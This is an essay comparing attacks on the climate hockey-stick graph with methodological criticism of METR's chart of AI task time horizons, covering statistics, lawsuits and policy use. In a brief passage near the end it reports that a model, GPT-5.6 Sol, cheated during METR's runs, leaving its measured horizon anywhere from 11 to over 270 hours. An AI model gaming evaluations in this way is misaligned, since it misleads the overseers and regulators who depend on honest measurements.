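The closest equivalent for AI may be in cybersecurity. Officials could plot the number of serious software flaws that AI systems find each week against the number that software companies can fix. Once AI systems find more flaws than companies can fix, a backlog builds up for attackers to exploit, much as patients build up outside a full hospital. If companies could fix 400 a week, and AI systems found 100 a week but doubled that number every four months, the backlog would start growing after eight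 months. These numbers are invented, but companies and governments could collect real ones.

AI could also raise the line for companies' capacity to fix flaws by writing the repairs, whereas a virus does not add hospital beds. A chart with a fixed line would then show the crisis arriving too early, so officials would also have to measure how fast that capacity was growing.

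## The attack on the climate hockey-stick graph

Critics have attacked the climate hockey-stick graph for more than twenty years, and the dispute has reached Congress and the courts. The graph shows average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere since the year 1000. They drift slightly downwards for nine centuries (the shaft) and then rise steeply in the twentieth century (the blade). It is an iconic chart, a single graph that stands for a whole body of evidence in public debate.

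### From tree rings to temperatures

Thermometers have covered most of the world for only about a century. For earlier periods, scientists use proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores whose yearly layers vary with the climate. Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1998), in *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries*, combined up to 112 proxies and long weather records in four steps:

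1. They reduced twentieth-century thermometer readings from around the world to a few dominant patterns. The first followed the century's warming, and the second was mostly El Niño.
2. They measured how closely each proxy followed these patterns between 1902 and 1980.
3. For each earlier year, they calculated which mix of patterns best fitted the proxies, and from that the average temperature.
4. They compared the results with thermometer readings from 1854 to 1901, which they had held back as a test.

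The further back they went, the fewer proxies they had. In the table, a score of 100% means a perfect match with the held-back readings, and 0% means no better than assuming the 1902–1980 average every year. The last row comes from a second paper, Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1999), *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium*.

| Reconstruction starts in | Proxies and records | Score for the hemisphere's average |
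|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 112 | 70–80% |
| 1700 | 74 | 60–70% |
| 1600 | 57 | 53% |
| 1400 | 22 | 51% |
| 1000 | 12 | 34% |

Three of the 12 proxies that reach back to the year 1000 were summaries of tree-ring records from North America. The reconstruction failed its test without the first of these summaries. The trees that dominated that summary grew high in the mountains of the western US, and some had grown faster than local temperatures could explain, perhaps because extra carbon dioxide helped them. Mann and his co-authors corrected for this by matching the summary to tree-ring records from further north. They advised caution in assuming that the summary had tracked temperature consistently over the centuries.

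### The grey band and the IPCC's summary

The 1999 graph has a shaded band of two standard errors on either side of the curve. If the method's assumptions hold, the true temperature for a given year should fall inside the band about 95% of the time. The researchers widened the band for the early centuries because their test had shown larger errors in slow, long-term changes. The band doesn't account for wrong assumptions, for example if the mountain trees were responding to something other than temperature.

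The paper drew no firm conclusion about which century was warmest, because the eleventh and twelfth centuries were within one standard error of the twentieth. But the decade up to 1998 was 0.45°C above the 1902–1980 average, compared with 0.11°C for the warmest earlier decade, 1166–1175. The reconstruction stops in 1980, so the figure for the recent decade comes from thermometers and the earlier one from proxies.

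The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001) printed the graph, with its uncertainty band, directly below a chart of thermometer readings since 1861. The summary called it "likely", which the IPCC defined as a 66–90% chance, that the 1990s were the millennium's warmest decade and 1998 its warmest year. The caption included a warning that uncertainty grew further back in time, but no mention of how much depended on one set of trees. UCAR's *Paleoclimate Reconstructions* later included a slide, with Bradley's name on it, that called the graph "infamous" and noted that the 1999 paper's full title included the words "uncertainties" and "limitations".

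### McIntyre and McKitrick's objection

Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, published their main criticism in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005). It concerns how the 1998 paper summarised the North American tree-ring data.

The 70 North American tree-ring sites would have outweighed the other proxies if each had been entered separately. The 1998 team therefore used principal components, which replace many series with a few weighted averages. The first component captures as much of the variation among the sites as one weighted average can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains.

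Before measuring variation, researchers normally centre each series by subtracting its average over the whole period, here 1400–1980. The 1998 team subtracted the average for 1902–1980 only. This makes little difference to a series that stays level, but if a series rises in the twentieth century, its earlier values all lie far from zero, and the calculation treats that distance as variation.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose every series fluctuates randomly with a variance of 1, but one is also two standard deviations higher from 1902 onwards. Those years make up 13.6% of the period.

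- Centred on the whole period, its variation is 1 + (0.136 × 0.864 × 2²), or about 1.5.
- Centred on the twentieth century, it is 1 + (0.864 × 2²), or about 4.5.

A level series scores 1 either way. The first component captures the most variation, so it gives far more weight to the series with the late rise.

McIntyre and McKitrick tested this on 10,000 sets of random series that had no real trend but drifted up and down about as persistently as the tree rings. With the 1998 method, the first component had a hockey-stick shape more than 99% of the time, compared with 15% under normal centring. In the real data, 15 sites with bristlecone and closely related foxtail pines accounted for 93% of the variation in the first component. With normal centring, the pines' distinctive pattern dropped from the first component to the fourth and explained less than 8% of the variation among the sites.

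They also disputed the score of 51%. Because random series put through the same procedure often scored well too, they argued that a reconstruction needed 59% to be statistically significant, whereas the 1998 team had used a threshold of zero.

### Why the shape largely survived

The simulations showed that the 1998 method could produce a hockey stick from random noise, but not that it had done so with the real tree data. The first component of the random series typically explained 13% of the variation and exceeded 23% in one run in a hundred. The first component of the real tree data explained 38%. This meant that the trees did share a pattern, but it was still unclear whether temperature had caused it.

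The order of the components also matters less than it seems, because the next step gives weight to those that match thermometer readings. A pattern in fourth place can still shape the result if researchers keep at least four components. Mann rejected the criticism on these grounds in a January 2005 blog post titled *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick*. He argued that the usual rule for deciding how many components to keep would retain two with his centring and five with the normal kind, so the bristlecones would still be included.

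Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann independently rebuilt the reconstruction, including a version that used the tree-ring series directly, without principal components, and got much the same curve. The IPCC's 2007 report, quoted in Hot Topic's *Hit somebody! (The hockey song)*, put the effect of their correction at about 0.05°C. Von Storch and Zorita (2005), in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, tested the centring in a simulated climate where they knew the true temperatures. They found the same flaw and judged its effect on the final curve very minor. Von Storch had argued a year earlier that the graph's method understated past temperature swings, so he had no reason to protect it.

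In a comment on McIntyre and McKitrick's paper, Huybers (2005) reproduced their statistics and agreed that the centring was biased. But he thought their alternative exaggerated the bias and their 59% threshold was much too high. They disputed this in a published reply. In Climate Audit's *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005), McIntyre also complained about "disinformation" over a supposed "MM reconstruction". He and McKitrick said they were testing someone else's curve, not proposing their own.

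Keeping more components answers the objection about centring but not the one about bristlecones. If the early part of the curve depends on a few mountain sites, it may represent the hemisphere poorly however carefully researchers centre the data.

### Later reconstructions

The best answer to that objection is a reconstruction based on many more proxies. Inkstain's *A New Hockey Stick* (2006) records that when a new reconstruction appeared that year, McIntyre objected that it was not independent because it reused 14 proxies from earlier studies, including bristlecones.

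In 2013, researchers from PAGES 2k, an international project on the climate of the last 2,000 years, reported that average temperatures in 1971–2000 were higher than at any time in nearly 1,400 years. They later assembled 692 proxy records from around the world, and in 2019 they applied seven statistical methods to these records. All seven showed exceptional warming in the late twentieth century. Neither the centring used in 1998 nor a few pines can explain agreement among so many records and methods, though McIntyre has criticised the project's choice of records too.

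The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers opened with a graph based on this work, covering 2,000 years. The IPCC stated with high confidence that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in at least the last 2,000 years. The blade has therefore held up well, but the shaft less so, since many later reconstructions show larger swings before 1900 than Mann's did.

### Barton's letters and the two reports of 2006

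In June 2005, Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes to ask for their data, computer code and details of their funding. He cited press coverage of McIntyre and McKitrick's work. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, called the investigation misguided and illegitimate. The two chairmen then requested separate reviews.

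| | National Research Council | Wegman report |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | Boehlert | Barton |
| Written by | 12 scientists, chaired by the climate scientist Gerald North | Three statisticians, led by Edward Wegman |
| The centring | Wrong, but with little effect on the result | Wrong, and the critics' case was valid |
| Other reconstructions | Supported the broad conclusion | Shared too many authors and data to count as independent |
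| Warmest period in 1,000 years | Plausible for the last few decades, with less confidence about the 1990s or 1998 | Not established by Mann's analysis |

The two reports disagreed less than one might expect, given that each side could quote one in its favour. North told Barton's committee that he did not dispute Wegman's criticisms, and that his own panel had said much the same. Wegman asked whether the 1998 and 1999 papers had proved their claims, while North's panel asked whether the claims were likely to be true given all the evidence. Wegman's team did not calculate how much correct centring would change the curve, which was what a legislator most needed to know.

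In 2011 a journal retracted an article that drew on the Wegman report's analysis of links between climate scientists, because the article contained plagiarised text. The retraction doesn't affect the conclusion about centring, which North's panel had reached separately.

### The 2009 emails

In November 2009, a hacker released more than 1,000 emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. In a 1999 email, Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in the density of some tree rings after 1960, when thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a report, Jones had replaced the later tree-ring values with thermometer readings and drawn the result as a single line.

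A British inquiry led by Muir Russell found in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt. But it judged that cover graph misleading, because nothing explained what Jones had done, and criticised the unit for a lack of openness. Pennsylvania State University, where Mann then worked, and the inspector general of the National Science Foundation investigated Mann and found no research misconduct. Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded documents from Mann's former university until the state's supreme court ruled in 2012 that he had no authority to demand them.

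### The defamation case

Mann's critics did not accept Penn State's verdict. In 2012 Rand Simberg, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, compared Mann to Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of sexually abusing children. Mark Steyn quoted the post on *National Review*'s website and called the hockey stick "fraudulent". Mann sued both men and their publishers.

The US Supreme Court declined to stop the case in 2019. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He objected to having a jury decide whether highly technical claims were true on a subject that arouses strong feelings, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc.* A judge dismissed the claims against the publishers in 2021.

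In February 2024 a jury awarded Mann $1 in compensation from each writer, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. It found Simberg liable for the Sandusky comparison but not for his criticism of Mann's research, according to Courthouse News. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge had reminded jurors they were not deciding "whether there's global warming". The statistician Abraham Wyner testified that Mann's work was misleading, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted a critic of the verdict who thought this testimony should have cleared Steyn.

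Most of the rulings since then have gone against Mann. In March 2025 the court cut the punitive damages against Steyn to $5,000. It also found that Mann and his lawyers had acted in bad faith by showing jurors a figure of $9.7 million for a lost grant when the correct figure was $112,000. Mann said he was "confident that neither I nor my lawyers did anything wrong", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The court also ordered him to pay about $1 million of the other side's legal fees. He later dropped his claims against *National Review* in return for not having to pay its share, about $530,000, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026), dated 22 January, upheld the bad-faith finding and set the penalty at $16,762.82 payable to Simberg and $11,404.80 to Steyn.

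The jury decided whether two writers had defamed a scientist, and the penalty concerned financial evidence, so neither the verdict nor the penalty was about past temperatures.

### Did fame attract the attack?

Mann thinks his opponents tried to discredit him in order to discredit his field and frighten other scientists. He calls singling out one scientist this way the "Serengeti strategy", after lions that pick off one zebra at the edge of the herd.

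McIntyre and McKitrick describe their work as a long-overdue check. They point out that the 1998 paper called its analysis "conventional" and never mentioned the unusual centring, which they found in a computer program on a public server. Mann and his co-authors acknowledged the centring in a 2004 correction. This part of the critics' account is persuasive because policymakers had relied on the graph for years before anyone outside the team examined the centring.

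The timing suggests that fame played a part. The first published challenge came in 2003, five years after the original paper but only two after the IPCC's summary. McIntyre has said he became curious when the Canadian government used the graph to promote the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. By the late 1990s several competing teams had found signs that recent warming was exceptional, according to Encyclopedia.pub, but Barton sent no letters about their graphs.

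Fame alone doesn't explain the attack, though. The Keeling curve, which shows carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, is also famous but has faced far less criticism, probably because it plots direct measurements. The hockey stick relied on a new and complicated method, made the boldest claims and contained a real mistake. Other kinds of evidence attract attacks too. In 1996 critics accused the climate scientist Benjamin Santer of improperly altering the text of an IPCC chapter. Governments also resisted the IPCC's burning embers, which rest on judgment, before the public saw the 2007 version.

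### Did the attack change policy or opinion?

The US government already opposed emissions limits before critics attacked the graph. In 1997, before the hockey stick existed, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty on the terms then under negotiation. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, two months after the IPCC's summary made the graph famous and two years before the first published critique.

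In June 2009, three years after the Wegman report, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions. The Senate abandoned its own version in 2010, after the emails appeared, but the country was also recovering from a recession and Democrats were short of votes. Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator cited the emails just before the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. His country had resisted emissions limits for years, so he seems to have used the emails strategically.

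Polls offer little evidence that the attack changed public opinion. According to the Pew Research Center, 77% of Americans saw solid evidence of global warming in January 2007, six months after the Wegman report. The figure fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, a month before the emails came out. The emails can't have caused that fall, though they may have deepened the doubts of people who already distrusted climate scientists.

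Most of the case for human-caused warming would have stood even if the graph had been completely discredited. The IPCC had concluded in 1995, three years before the first hockey-stick paper, that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. That conclusion drew on thermometer records, the physics of greenhouse gases, and comparisons of observed warming patterns with those that climate models predict from different causes. The IPCC's 2001 summary cited the reconstructions as a further sign that recent warming was not entirely natural.

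The attack had a clearer effect on how the IPCC presented its evidence. Its 2007 report plotted about a dozen reconstructions by different teams on one chart, so readers could see how much the results differed.

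## How well METR's time-horizon chart withstands criticism

Critics of the hockey-stick graph found a mistake, but correcting it barely changed the curve. METR's time-horizon chart also contained a mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026. Critics have challenged every step behind the chart, from the choice of tasks to the forecast. Some of these problems affect the estimates of how long a task each model can complete. Others affect the growth rate, which matters more for a forecast.

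### Errors in the level and in the growth rate

Suppose every human timing is too long by the same factor, k. Each measured time horizon is then k times the true one:

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂(k)

On a logarithmic axis, the whole line moves up and the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with task length raises later points more than earlier ones, because newer models have longer horizons. This makes the line too steep and the doubling time too short. The table uses invented errors to show the difference. In each row, the measured horizon has doubled every seven months, from one minute to eight hours.

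| Error in the human timings | True horizon now | True doubling time | Years until month-long tasks (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 7 months | 2.6 |
| All five times too long | 1.6 hours | 7 months | 3.9 |
| None at one minute, rising steadily to fivefold at eight hours | 1.6 hours | 9.5 months | 5.3 |

Growth is exponential in all three rows, but the error that grows with task length delays the forecast twice as much as the uniform error does.

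### The choice of tasks

During 2025 the longest time horizon on the chart rose from about one hour to nearly five. But in December of that year, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The post also warned that AI companies could raise their scores by training models on similar problems, because METR had published descriptions of the tasks.

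METR's staff accept much of this. In January METR (2026) published a list of the chart's limitations by one of its main authors, who wrote that the number of tasks had been adequate at first but was becoming a problem. METR then enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or longer. With so few hard tasks, METR can't tell how far a strong model's abilities extend. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

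Some models may also have seen the answers during training. Nathan Witkin, whose critique Transformer published, estimated that about a third of the original medium-length tasks had public solutions. METR tested for this by recalculating horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, which suggests that memorised answers did not raise scores much. However, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because it had done very well on a few machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

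The choice of tasks can affect the growth rate too. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. Some of the difference comes from newer models and some from the new tasks.

A program can score every task in this set, and models do worse on other work. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, although it reports similar exponential trends in other fields.

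METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update found continued exponential progress in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has answered part of the criticism by testing other kinds of work, and the results support the critics' view that success on software tasks doesn't carry over to everything else.

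### The human timings

Witkin mainly objects that the people METR timed were too slow, which makes AI models look more capable than they are. METR had about three successful attempts per medium-length task, and it found the participants mostly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. In a separate check on problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside participants.

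The objection about pay is the weakest of these. Participants who worked slowly earned more for the task but gave up time they could have spent on other paid work. METR also gave the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average completion time, which could roughly double that person's pay.

The engineers' speed is better evidence. METR agrees that experts who already know a project would be faster. If they were faster by the same factor on every task, only the chart's level would be wrong. Witkin argues that expertise saves more time on long tasks, which would make the true growth rate lower, as in the last row of the table. But he also cites METR's finding that people spent 25 to 75% of their time on some short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead would make short tasks look too long, and correcting for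 it would raise the estimated growth rate.

METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted them and found that this raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between participants would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

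ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger participants. If it had, the longest tasks would take an average professional longer than METR recorded, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Tom Cunningham, a METR employee, has raised a more serious problem. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR relies on estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. According to METR (2026), about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR considers this very uncertain. The correction would have little effect on models older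 than Claude Opus 4.5.

The November update may not solve this problem. Newsroom America describes the update's new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer", and few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

### The fitted success curve

METR made its mistake when fitting each model's success curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The program penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves fell too gradually. This made the strongest models' curves cross 50% at longer task lengths. METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

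This error affected the level and, slightly, the growth rate. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years. If the latest value is 20% too high and the value from two years earlier is right, the true doubling time is about 4.2 months. If the latest value must be cut by 40%, the doubling time is still only about 4.6 months.

METR also tried other kinds of curve, and reasonable choices lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The method is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had failed a few, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results shortened the horizon because failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so the success rate drops to 50% at a longer task length.

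*How to game the METR plot* argued that METR's choice of curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied by fitting a different kind of curve, and another commenter used a method that didn't assume any particular shape. Both found exponential growth, and the post's author accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. Fithian also points out that METR doesn't use models' release dates when it calculates their horizons, so if models had stopped improving, their horizons would have stopped rising.

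However, the exponential growth is in the length of tasks, not necessarily in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. An official therefore can't conclude from a doubled time horizon that the model became twice as capable.

### The 50% threshold

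Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the excitement about Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR put at 16 hours or more. He argued that reliability is the main weakness of current AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it.

METR agrees that a 50% horizon doesn't show which tasks people can safely hand over, and says some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. It also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Stricter thresholds shorten the horizon far more. If a model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a success curve with a slope of β = 1, its 99% horizon would be only about ten minutes. Nobody has reliably measured a 99% horizon. METR estimates that doing so would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths,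 almost all of them free of faults.

The success threshold affects the growth rate only if the slope of the success curve changes. If the slope stays constant, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace. METR reports very similar trends for the two, but it calculates both from the same fitted curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements.

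A fixed threshold may also be too strict, because people, like models, fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models' success rates with those of METR's human participants and suggests that AI could match people on tasks of any length by about 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human success rates little weight because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks.

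### The trend line and its extrapolation

An exponential curve fits METR's data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, but that doesn't show the growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

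The METR author who listed the chart's limitations also warns against reading much into a horizon of months or years. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, which none of the tasks in METR's earlier set did. Forecasts that assume growth will speed up are even less certain. In the AI Futures Project's well-known model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

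Cheating by AI models has made the latest part of the trend hard to interpret. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. If horizons had doubled every four months after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, they would have reached about 24 hours by June. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest that progress slowed down, and the other two would suggest that it sped up.

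### Comparison with other indicators

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data on real work inside AI companies. By his calculations, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also derives horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and these are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

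The long horizons in that comparison are forecasters' estimates, not METR measurements. The forecasters noticed that among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on Epoch's index, and they used this to estimate horizons for newer models. These estimates can't confirm METR's chart, because they assume that its trend holds.

OpenAI's data also give a less gloomy picture at the 50% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its AI agents completed real research tasks on their own:

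| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is therefore about five months, which is between METR's long-run estimate and its recent ones. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam may therefore be right that reliable performance is improving slowly, even though the 50% horizon is growing about as fast as METR's chart suggests.

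This calculation is rough because it uses two figures for each month and extends the curve far below two hours to reach 80%. OpenAI also estimated the human times and chose what to publish. Researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Epoch's index doesn't depend on METR's human timings, so it is a more independent check than estimates derived from the index. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. In both fields a program can check the answers, which makes it easier for companies to train models on them. METR's original tasks can also be checked this way. The agreement between Epoch's and METR's results is therefore good evidence that progress has sped up on work a program can check, but it provides little evidence about work that is harder to check.

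The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity series has grown about as fast as METR's recent trend. It uses different tasks, so a few badly chosen METR tasks can't explain the agreement. But both organisations measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans, and both have few timings for their longest tasks, so they could be making the same mistake.

| Evidence | What it shares with METR's chart | What it can check |
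|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses by Fithian and ErnestScribbler | Tasks and test results | METR's calculations |
| Horizons estimated from Epoch's index | METR's past trend | Nothing about that trend |
| Epoch's index itself | Emphasis on work a program can mark | Whether progress appears on other tests |
| UK cybersecurity series | Human time as the measure of difficulty | Growth on different tasks |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Human time, estimated by the company | Whether progress carries over to real work |

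### Methodological or political criticism

Most published criticism of the chart concerns its methods. It comes from statisticians, writers on AI, anonymous forum users and METR's own staff. Some critics have reanalysed METR's public data, and METR employees have answered them in detail, though METR gave no comment before Transformer published Witkin's piece. No congressional committee appears to have demanded METR's records, as Joe Barton demanded those of the scientists behind the hockey stick graph.

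Opponents of AI regulation could use METR's ties and influence to attack it politically. Fithian writes that the chart helped inspire calls for an AI slowdown, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and shares office space with AI safety groups. METR also receives free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. The public would find an attack on METR's independence easier to follow than one on its success curves.

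METR's publicity is another weak point. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praises most of the original paper's warnings about its limits but complains that METR's blog and social media posts left them out. Witkin makes a similar complaint. An opponent could use those posts to accuse METR of exaggeration without finding any error in its data.

But many people who oppose regulation also benefit from the chart. AI companies have competed for the longest time horizon, and investors study the chart for signs that the boom will continue. A politician who wants more data centres and fewer rules has little reason to argue that AI is improving more slowly than METR reports. This may be why no one has organised an attack on the chart, but that could change if a law relied on time horizons.

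### What a policy argument would lose

An error in the chart would weaken some policy arguments more than others, depending on how they use it. An official who wants a regulator in place before AI can do month-long tasks needs to know when AI will reach that point. In the invented example, a fivefold error that grew with task length delayed that date by less than three years. Setting up a regulator can also take years, so the official could still have good reason to start now.

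A law that used time horizons to decide what companies may do would be far more vulnerable. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a government body limit how fast capabilities grow. If that body set the limit in time horizons, a company with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol could argue that the model's time horizon was 11 hours, while the regulator argued that it was 270 hours. The law would need rules for scoring cheating and choosing tasks, and probably a second measure that didn't depend on human timings.

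Arguments based on what AI has already done would hold up without the chart. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and two models broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network. But those events don't show how fast capabilities are growing. Epoch's index could still show that, but few voters would know what a 15-point gain means, while most can picture a task that takes a person a day.
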